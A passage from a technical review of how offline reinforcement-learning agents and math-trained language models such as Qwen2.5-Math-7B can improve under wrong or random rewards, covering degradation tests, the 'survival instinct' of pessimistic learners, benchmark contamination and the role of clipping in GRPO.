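D = \frac{\max\{J_{\text{true}} - \max(J_{\text{avg}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}),\, 0\}}{J_{\text{true}} - \min(J_{\text{avg}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}})} \times 100\%.
$$

Each *J* is a score on the true task. The numerator is the true reward's score minus the best alternative's, and the denominator is the true reward's score minus the worst alternative's. In Maze2D-umaze, where the agent steers a ball to a target in a small maze, the policy trained on the true reward scored 104.4, compared with 56.5 for the average reward, 55.0 for the zero reward and 49.5 for the random policy. The degradation is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5) = 47.9 / 54.9, or about 87%.

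Shin and colleagues set a 20% threshold and kept five of the 17 datasets, which are the first five in this table. The last part of most dataset names describes the policy that produced the recordings.

| Dataset | Degradation | True reward | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 87.3% | 104.4 | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 |
| Maze2D-medium | 86.3% | 134.6 | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 |
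| Flow-merge-random (traffic) | 57.7% | 160.3 | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Kitchen-complete (robot arm) | 25.0% | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Halfcheetah-random | 20.0% | 11.0 | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 |
| Halfcheetah-medium | 2.5% | 4,096.0 | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 |
| Hopper-medium | 0% | 1,152.1 | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 |

The maze datasets pass the test because the recorded ball travels between randomly chosen places, so its movements don't reveal which target is rewarded. On hopper-medium, training with a constant reward produced a slightly better policy than training with the true reward.

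This matters when testing a learned reward. On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, one version of the preference method scored 93.5 in Maze2D-umaze and 93.6 on hopper-medium. The average reward scores about 13 in Maze2D-umaze and 104 on hopper-medium. The maze result is therefore good evidence that the method had learned a useful reward, but the hopper-medium result is no evidence of that.

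### What the degradation score depends on

Whether a dataset passes the test can depend on the formula used to calculate degradation. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), divided by the size of the true-reward score and used a threshold of 25%. This gave halfcheetah-random a degradation of 539%, because its true-reward score of 11 is so close to zero. The later formula gives 19.98%, just below the later version's threshold, though the researchers kept the dataset. The kitchen figures are also doubtful. In kitchen-mixed, the average reward scored higher than the true reward, so the formula gives zero, but the table lists 16.7%.

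The algorithm matters at least as much. The main table reports results for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three runs. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, AWR's score degraded by 4.6%. The score of conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions missing from the data, fell from 5,603 with the true reward to 1,145 with the average reward, a degradation of about 73% by the same formula.

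A degradation of zero can also mean that the algorithm failed with the true reward. The algorithm BEAR scored 18.6 in Maze2D-medium with the true reward, less than the random policy. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR scored only 468 with the true reward and 511 with the average reward, so its zero degradation is weak evidence about expert data. BEAR provides better evidence there, scoring 11,329 with the true reward and 11,269 with the average reward.

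Shin and colleagues show exactly why AWR can ignore a missing reward. It copies recorded actions, but gives more weight to those that led to a higher return than usual. Its policy maximises

$$
\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{s,a} - V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right],
$$

where *R* is the return that followed the action, *V* is the estimated average return from that state, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. If every reward is zero, then *R* and *V* are zero, every weight is exp(0) = 1, and only the behaviour-cloning objective remains. AWR trained on zero rewards will therefore do well whenever the recorded behaviour is good.

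A constant reward is not always so empty. If some recordings end sooner than others, a positive constant gives the longer ones a higher return and so a larger weight. This probably explains the results on hopper-random, where AWR scored 29.1 with zero rewards, 129.8 with the average reward and 123.3 with the true one. (Episode length also matters when an agent acts for itself, but there the agent's own behaviour determines the length.)

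### Hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah

Some agents trained on wrong rewards did far better than the behaviour in their data, which copying cannot explain. Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents to investigate this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), including those used to choose settings. They replaced the true rewards with zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards, in 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another benchmark.

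They compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL) are popular in practice. The Decision Transformer predicts the action that would fit a requested return and has no explicit pessimism.

The D4RL datasets come from three simulated robots. Hopper has one leg and walker2d has two, and their episodes end early if they fall. Halfcheetah runs on two legs and its episodes always last 1,000 steps. These are ATAC's scores, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100:

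| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
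| Halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, agents trained on each of the three wrong rewards scored higher than agents trained on the true one, and roughly twice as high as the recorded behaviour. The true reward gives the hopper +1 for every step it stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The negated reward penalises both staying up and moving forward, yet agents trained on it stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings and 541 for cloned policies.

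Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the robots to what they call a *length bias*. In most of the hopper and walker2d datasets, longer recordings have higher returns, and in hopper-medium the return is almost proportional to length. The halfcheetah recordings all have the same length. On halfcheetah-medium, training with wrong rewards gave about the same score as cloning. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, which mixes mediocre and excellent running, ATAC lost about half its score without the true reward.

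Two other results fit this account. The medium-replay datasets come from many different policies, so they contain both good and bad ways to stay upright, and the true reward helped a great deal. Expert datasets contain little except good behaviour, so agents trained on halfcheetah-expert scored highly whichever reward was used in training, even though that dataset has no length bias.

### Why a pessimistic agent stays within the data

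Hopper-medium has many recordings of the robot upright, but the version used with wrong rewards has none of the moment when it falls. A pessimistic learner gives low values to states and actions missing from the data. An action's value includes the value of the state it leads to, so an action that tips the robot towards a fall also gets a low value. This lowers the value of the action before it, and so on backwards through the recording. The agent therefore learns to avoid actions that would take it outside the data many steps later.

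Behaviour cloning does not account for what happens after an action. A cloned policy copies actions that are common in the current state, even if the recordings that contain them ended in a fall shortly afterwards.

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not part of the study, shows why a negative reward need not change the agent's choice. Suppose that every recorded step earns −1, that γ is 0.99, and that the learner values anything outside the data at −200. Staying within the data forever is worth −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. Leaving after *t* steps is worth

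$$
-100\,(1-\gamma^t) - 200\,\gamma^t = -100 - 100\,\gamma^t,
$$

which is lower for every *t*. The agent does best to stay, although each step costs it something.

A wrong reward can still lead the agent out of the data if the pessimism is too weak. A route that earned +1 per step for *t* steps before leaving the data would be worth 100 − 300γ^*t*. When *t* is at least 41, that exceeds −100, and the agent would choose this route over one that stayed within the data at −1 per step. A larger penalty outside the data would raise this threshold.

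Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct", though it results from how the algorithm estimates values. It produces good behaviour only if the policies that stay within the data are good. In hopper-medium they mostly are, because a hopper that stays up for a long time in these recordings is also moving forward.

### The grid world with a key and lava

Li and colleagues also built an example small enough to follow by hand. An agent on a five-by-five grid can step forward or turn left or right, and has 20 steps to reach a key. The reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for lava, and −0.01 for any other action. Once the agent reaches the key, it stays there for the rest of the episode without further penalty.

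The dataset has 500 episodes. The agent takes one best route to the key in 100 of them and one route into the lava in the other 400. The recording stops as soon as the agent touches lava, while the successful episodes run to the end.

Behaviour cloning copied the majority behaviour in the dataset and ended up in the lava, with a return of −1.19. PEVI reached the key and earned 0.92, the best possible return, whether it trained on the true, zero, random or negated rewards.

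The researchers used a penalty of β/√*n* for an action that occurs *n* times in the data at that step. They gave any unrecorded action at step *h* the value

$$
V_{\min,h} = \tilde{V}_{\min,h} - \beta\,(20-h+1) - 1,
$$

where the first term on the right is the lowest return still possible under the reward in use. For illustration, let β = 1 and suppose that the lava route takes five steps. With zero rewards, the 20 steps of the key route each carry a penalty of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the route is worth −2. The five steps to the lava carry penalties of 1/√400 = 0.05 each, but the recording then stops, and the value of the unrecorded remainder is −16. That route is worth −16.25.

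With negated rewards, the agent gets −1 for the key and +1 for the lava, yet it still goes to the key. The key route has a value of −2.92, compared with −16.21 for the lava route.

This works because of the rule for stopping the recordings. If the lava episodes had also run for all 20 steps, their penalties would add up to only −1, because they are four times as common. PEVI would then choose the lava with zero rewards. With the true reward it would still choose the key, at −1.08 against −2.19, so the same algorithm would need a correct reward to avoid the lava.

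### The theorem and the estimate of data bias

The general result of Li and colleagues assumes that the data cover everything the best policy does. If the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data have a *positive bias*, then for any reward *r̃* in a chosen class, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

$$
V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\hat{\pi}} \le O(\iota),
$$

where *r* is the true reward, π\* is the best policy for it, and ι shrinks towards zero as the pessimism and the amount of data increase. The probability of leaving the data, averaged over time with discounting, has a bound of the same order.

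The data are 1/ε-positively biased if every policy that stays almost entirely within them and comes close to the best possible return on a wrong reward also comes within about ε of the best true return. The theorem therefore assumes that these policies are good under the true reward, and proves that pessimism leads the algorithm to one of them. It does not address the difficulty of finding such a policy in practice.

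For real datasets, Li and colleagues propose to estimate the bias by training with all three wrong rewards and taking the worst result:

$$
\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat{J}^{*}}{\max\{\hat{J}^{*} - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\, 0\}}.
$$

Here *Ĵ*\* is the estimated best possible score. If it is 100, ATAC's results give estimates of 100 / (100 − 91.5), or about 12, for hopper-medium and 100 / (100 − 41.0), or about 1.7, for halfcheetah-medium-expert. On hopper-expert and walker2d-expert, ATAC scored above 100 with every wrong reward, so the estimate is infinite.

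This formula is stricter than the degradation percentage, which uses the best of the uninformative alternatives. A dataset can fail the degradation test because one constant reward works well, yet have a low estimated bias because the negated reward does badly. The constant reward is the relevant baseline for comparing learned rewards, since a method that does no better gives no evidence that its learned reward helps.

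Like the degradation percentage, the estimate depends on the combination of dataset and algorithm, although its name refers only to the data. With CQL's scores, the bias of hopper-medium is only 1.6.

### Two changes besides the reward

In their hopper and walker2d experiments with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues changed the data as well as the reward, removing the transitions in which the robot falls. Had these transitions stayed in the data, an agent could have "survived" by falling over.

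A control experiment removed the same transitions but kept the true reward. ATAC's score on hopper-medium changed little, from 84.8 to 88.1. CQL's score on walker2d-medium fell from 81.4 to 2.1, about the same as its 2.0 with zero rewards. Since CQL failed there even with the correct reward, its failure with zero rewards doesn't show whether it needs a correct one. For CQL and IQL, the fair comparison is with the true reward after the same removal.

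The researchers also used the true reward to choose settings, which someone without a reward could not have done. For each dataset and each kind of reward, they tried up to four settings, mostly controlling the degree of pessimism, and kept the one that performed best under the true reward. They did not tune the Decision Transformer. On hopper-medium, they chose a pessimism setting for ATAC of 100 with zero and random rewards, 10 with the true reward and 1 with the negated one.

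The final results come from ten new runs of the chosen settings, which guards against picking a lucky run, but two tuning runs per setting were sometimes too few. With random rewards on hopper-medium-expert, PSPI averaged 101.1 in tuning but 58.8 in the final runs.

A separate experiment tested whether pessimistic agents stay within safe data. The researchers removed every unsafe transition from 16 datasets and trained ATAC on the rest with the usual rewards. The agents stayed within the permitted safety cost on nine datasets and exceeded it on the other seven, most severely in tasks that involve driving in circles. Pessimism seems to encourage an agent to stay within the data but doesn't guarantee it.

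### Success on new goals

The Meta-World experiments are the most directly relevant to memorisation, because the researchers tested each agent on 50 goals that were not in its dataset. For each task they recorded 110 attempts by a hand-written controller, 100 of them with added noise.

When inserting a peg into the side of a box, cloned policies succeeded 58% of the time. ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards, 83% with random rewards and 92% with negated ones. Even the agents trained with wrong rewards had learned something that carried over to new goals. The results varied by task. When picking objects from a bin, cloned policies succeeded 72% of the time, while ATAC did not exceed 50% with any reward.

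The recorded data again accounted for much of the result. Li and colleagues had changed Meta-World so that an episode ended on success, and they treated the completed task as a state in which the agent could remain forever. Failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. In the original benchmark, every episode lasts 500 steps, whether or not it succeeds, and the researchers expect no positive bias there in general.

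A good score after training on random rewards therefore shows that the recordings and the algorithm's pessimism were already enough to produce most of the solution, but not that the policy memorised its environment. An agent that stays within the data may have learned a general skill, as the peg-insertion agents had, or may be repeating familiar movements. The D4RL tests used the same environment as the recordings, so their scores can't be used to tell which of these happened.

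Success also does not mean that the agent memorised the random rewards. Each transition's random reward stayed fixed, so an agent could in principle have memorised them, but the test scored only its performance on the true task. Measuring memorisation would require comparing the agent's value estimates with the rewards in the dataset.

### Later benchmarks

Because of this effect, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses datasets on which agents fail with random or constant rewards, citing the work on survival.

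Researchers still test learned rewards on the older datasets, a use that Shin and colleagues warned about. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use D4RL and an image-based version of it to test whether rewards learned from preferences lead to good policies. *PrefMoE* (2026) compares methods for learning rewards from human preferences on the medium-expert and medium-replay datasets of hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah, as well as on mazes and Meta-World. On walker2d-medium-expert, IQL scored 106.2 with zero rewards in the 2023 experiments and 111.0 with the true ones, which leaves little room to measure the benefit of a learned reward. On hopper-medium-expert, IQL scored 52.8 with zero rewards and 109.2 with the true ones, so that dataset can be a useful test with IQL, even though it is a poor one with ATAC, which scored 106.4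 with zero rewards and 104.2 with the true ones.

Another option is to use data collected without a particular task in mind. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) tests preference learning on ExORL, a dataset gathered by agents that explored without a task reward. Such data are less likely to favour one task by accident, but only a run with wrong rewards can confirm this for a given task and algorithm.

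Work on factory scheduling supports the idea that broad data make the reward more important. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trains offline agents on randomly generated schedules, which show the consequences of many more choices than schedules from good heuristics do. The aim is to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last job finishes. If *M*(*s*ₜ) is the makespan of the partial schedule at step *t*, the reward is

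$$
r_t = M(s_t) - M(s_{t+1}),
$$

so the rewards of a complete schedule add up to its starting value minus its final makespan. Maximising the return is then the same as finishing as early as possible. When the researchers broke this link between reward and objective, or trained on incomplete schedules, the advantage of the random data shrank or reversed.

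## Random rewards in training language models on mathematics

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then draws one. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the state is the problem plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. The model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining* on a large body of text, before reinforcement learning begins. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check gives an answer a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise.

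In 2025, researchers replaced this check with a coin flip, and one model's score on a standard mathematics test still rose by more than 20 percentage points. The result resembles those of the offline experiments, in which agents did well on the true task after training on wrong rewards. In RLVR, however, the model writes its own answers, so a fixed set of recordings cannot explain its success. Researchers disagree about whether the training brought out memorised test answers, useful habits from pretraining, or something else.

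### How RLVR changes a model

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 16.
2. The check gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
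4. The algorithm changes the network's weights so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less probable.
5. It makes several such updates before the model writes new answers, and ignores any further gain from moving a token's probability past a set limit.

If one answer in a group of four is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

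The limit in the last step is called *clipping*. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, *A* the answer's advantage and ε the limit, usually 0.2. For each token, the algorithm maximises

$$
\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),
$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Once a token in a good answer has become 1.2 times as probable, making it more probable still brings no further benefit.

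The model can learn only from answers that it writes. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, showed this by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 attempts before training, so it never earned a reward and still never produced it afterwards. In another task, when they gave partial credit for steps towards a solution, a model learned to solve a problem it had rarely solved before.

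### Gains from wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model of about seven billion parameters that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. They compared five rewards, using the same training problems and settings for each, and tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems on which it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
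|---|---|---|
| True | The correct final answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the untrained model gave most often | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box that the instructions ask for | 13.8 |

The random reward is the most surprising of these. It is redrawn with a new coin flip for every answer, so the model cannot have succeeded by memorising the rewards the way the maze agents did.

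The gain also cannot come from most of the rewarded answers being correct. If a model answers a problem correctly 12 times out of 16, about six of the rewarded answers will be correct, but so will about six of the penalised ones. The average advantage is zero for both correct and incorrect answers.

The incorrect reward still carries some information. The researchers suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them may have reinforced mostly sound reasoning. The model also had to give its final answer in a readable form to get any reward.

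Other models responded differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with the true reward and stayed roughly flat with the random, incorrect and format rewards. Meta's Llama models gained little from those three rewards or got worse. Within the Qwen family, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved more slowly with random rewards, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one.

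The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder competition for school students, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with the true reward and 10.2 with the random one. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after all the models in the study had been released, the true reward had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer problems differed more from Qwen's pretraining data.

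### The starting score and the use of Python

Part of the gain comes from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several prompts. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with the official prompt, 63.2% with one from another research project, and 68.8% when they put a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before the problem. Training with random rewards under the official prompt raised the score to about 70.8%, only two points above the untrained model's score with the Latin. Not every irrelevant text had this effect, but a 21-point gain is weak evidence of improved reasoning when a change of prompt can nearly match it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several RLVR studies, arguing that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed what better prompting achieves.

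Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers before training, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the answers without code. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.) With random rewards, the share of answers with code rose gradually to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

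The researchers then tried to change the use of Python directly. When they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with a sentence proposing to use Python, its score rose by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. When they gave the format reward only to answers without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. But the same restriction did not reduce the gain on MATH-500 with the incorrect reward, so Python cannot be the whole explanation. Discouraging repetitive text also helped.

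This account explains why the same reward can have opposite effects on different models. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, but only 21.0% of the answers with code were correct, compared with 40.0% of those without. Writing code more often would not help such a model. The account does not explain how random rewards could make any habit more frequent.

### Evidence that the model had memorised the test

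Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had already memorised many of the test problems. Web pages and code repositories contain MATH-500 problems with their solutions, and Qwen's pretraining data, drawn from a large part of the web, could have included them. The presence of test problems in training data is called *contamination*.

To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first part of a problem and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. Given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as it appears in MATH-500, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. It then gave the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B produced a different question about divisors.

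The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly when it had the first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen2.5, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. A model could not work out how an unfinished question ends from mathematical skill alone, so this is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included the wording of many MATH-500 problems, probably with solutions. The newer Qwen3 models show a similar pattern.

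The evidence that random rewards raised the score by bringing out those memories is weaker. The model could complete about 273 of the 500 problems, and random rewards raised the number of correct answers by about 107. If the gain came from recall, most of the newly solved problems should be among those 273, but Wu and colleagues do not report that comparison. Shao and colleagues give a reason to doubt that recall explains the gain. The model remained accurate when the numbers in familiar problems were changed, which it could not do by recalling the original answers. It could still have memorised a method for solving each type of problem. When the problems were retold with a different story, the model stopped using code.

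Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain was adaptation to a template. They tested the models with a *chat template*, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not learned to use such a template in pretraining and scored much lower with it than without it. With training, its score rose to roughly the level the untrained model reached without the template. A model can recover in this way whether or not it has memorised the problems, so this part of the gain does not help decide between the explanations.

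### Training on new arithmetic problems

To rule out contamination, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. The problems combined whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes in up to 20 steps. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 700 five-step problems or 700 ten-step problems, and tested it on 300 others with the same number of steps.

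The correct answers were often long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly. A reward of 1 for an exact match would have given it hardly anything to learn from, so the researchers used a graded reward. For an answer *a* and a correct value *b*, it was

$$
r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),
$$

where this ϵ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct value is 6,490.42, an answer of 6,490 earns 0.79, and an answer that is 10% too high earns 0.45.

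With the correct reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better on average than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random or incorrect rewards, it showed at most small and unstable gains, which were even smaller on the ten-step problems. Inverting the correct reward made its performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500, since a general strength in mathematics should have produced similar gains on new problems.

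The comparison does not isolate contamination, because the problems and rewards also differed in other ways. MATH-500 problems require the model to find a method, while the new problems only require long and exact calculation. The correct reward gave partial credit, but the random reward, as the study defines it, was still 0 or 1. The Python explanation would also predict little improvement here, since a model cannot multiply long decimals more easily by writing code it cannot run. A closer comparison would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as MATH-500, with the same rewards. AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench are closer to this, and random rewards helped much less on AIME 2025 than on the older edition. Other researchers have looked for gains on synthetic problems in versions of a model saved at different stages of its training.

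Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training by the length of the longest sequence of words they shared. With random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the new arithmetic, on a scale from 0 to 1. They take this as a further sign of recall. But the similarity with the correct reward was also much higher on MATH-500 (0.56) than on the arithmetic (about 0.2), so much of the difference may come from the type of problem.

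### Looking for the memories inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the network. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on a wrong reward.

They first measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If the model gives the *T* tokens of an answer the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_*T*, the answer's perplexity is

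$$
(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}.
$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5, its perplexity on that text is 2. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the problem, rose. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers infer that Qwen was learning to go directly from a familiar problem to its stored answer, while its general command of language got slightly worse.

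They then looked for the layers responsible. A network of this kind processes text in a series of layers, each with a component called an MLP, which earlier research had linked to stored facts. The researchers concentrated on problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and changed parts of the trained network:

| Change to the trained network | MATH-500 subset | MinervaMath subset |
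|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 88% |
| Original MLP weights in layers 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| Original MLP weights in layers 21–22 | 92% | 78% |
| Original network throughout | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed more than half of the improvement on the MATH-500 subset. It had almost no effect on problems that the model had answered correctly all along, or on the LiveMathBench subset. The researchers also tried the reverse on the MinervaMath subset, keeping the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22. The model then scored 46%, slightly below the original network, so these layers do not produce the gain by themselves. The researchers describe them as a trigger for retrieval that works together with other parts of the network.

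Another experiment strengthened or weakened ten units in a layer while the model was answering. Doing this in layer 18 raised accuracy on the contaminated tests by up to 4.4 points or lowered it by 3.8. It had no consistent effect on clean problems.

These interventions show that the middle layers contribute to the gain. It is less certain that those layers hold memorised answers, because the researchers selected problems on which the model had improved, and it could have improved for other reasons. The original network scored 78% on the MATH-500 subset, which was supposed to contain only problems it got wrong, so its failures must have depended heavily on how the researchers ran the test. MinervaMath is also a doubtful example of contamination. Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete only one of the 272 MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of each, yet restoring the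 middle layers reduced accuracy there even more than on MATH-500.

Yan and colleagues' final experiment used a detector that checked layer 19 for signs of memorisation and weakened 50 units only when it found them. It found such signs on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems, and the model then failed on 19 of the 128 but still solved the other 109. It never found them on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the scores there stayed the same. The detector clearly distinguishes MATH-500 from the newer tests, but because the units were never weakened on those tests, the experiment cannot show how weakening them would have affected the scores.

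### How clipping could favour familiar answers

None of this explains how random rewards could push the model in any consistent direction. Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the cause, first as a hypothesis in June 2025 and then as the main explanation in the version they posted in February 2026.

Without clipping, random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, and the pushes average out to zero. With clipping, the balance changes once a probability has moved past the limit. Suppose that a token has become more than 1.2 times as probable as when the model wrote the answer. A positive advantage no longer pushes it up, because the clipped objective is flat there, but a negative advantage still pushes it down. On average, the token's probability therefore falls. Below 0.8 times the old probability the opposite happens, and on average it rises. If μ is the average size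 of the positive advantages multiplied by how often they occur, the average push on the ratio ρ is

$$
\begin{cases}
+\mu & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon,\\
0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon,\\
-\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon.
\end{cases}
$$

This rule can push a very likely token's probability up but not down, because a probability can't exceed 1. With a limit of 0.2, a token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02 before the downward push began. The upward push still begins if it falls below 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. For a token that starts at 0.02, the downward push begins at only 0.024.

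| Starting probability | Upward push below | Downward push above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 (never reached) |

Every token with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, has this protection. Over many updates, the model should therefore become even more likely to produce outputs that were already likely. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these include Python code, which tends to accompany correct answers.

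Wu and colleagues also use the clipping argument to support contamination. They found that before training, tokens in the correct MATH-500 answers typically had high probabilities, while those for the ten-step arithmetic typically had probabilities of 0.5. Clipping would then strengthen memorised answers and do little for the arithmetic. The clipping account is compatible with both memorised answers and useful habits because it explains only how training strengthens what the model has already learned.

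To test the role of clipping, Shao and colleagues removed its effect in three ways. In the standard setup, the model wrote 1,024 answers at a time and the algorithm used them for eight updates. The first update can't trigger clipping, because no probability has changed yet. They therefore made the update batches larger in one experiment and collected fewer answers in another, so that each set of answers was used for only one update. In a third experiment, they switched clipping off in the code.

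With clipping, random rewards raised the score by about 21 points and made the model use Python more often. Without clipping, the model did not improve on average. Some of the runs without clipping made only one update for every eight in the runs with clipping, which could also explain why they changed so little. When the researchers switched clipping off but kept all eight updates, results varied widely between runs, and some reached high scores.

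The probability of a reward made surprisingly little difference. The model eventually gained 15 to 20 points even when each answer had a 0.1% chance of earning a reward of 1. At that rate, a group of 16 answers has a 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, chance of containing any reward. With 64 problems per step, the model can therefore learn from only about one problem at each step. When the probability was zero, the model did not change, as the advantage formula predicts.

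### Objections to the clipping account

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping, and got a different result. Runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with clipping got worse. Stricter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1 made little difference. Some of those runs failed to improve, and the successful ones all reached about 70%.

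They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model. They calculated that, with their training settings, the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction due to clipping, and concluded that the correction was too small to teach the model anything.

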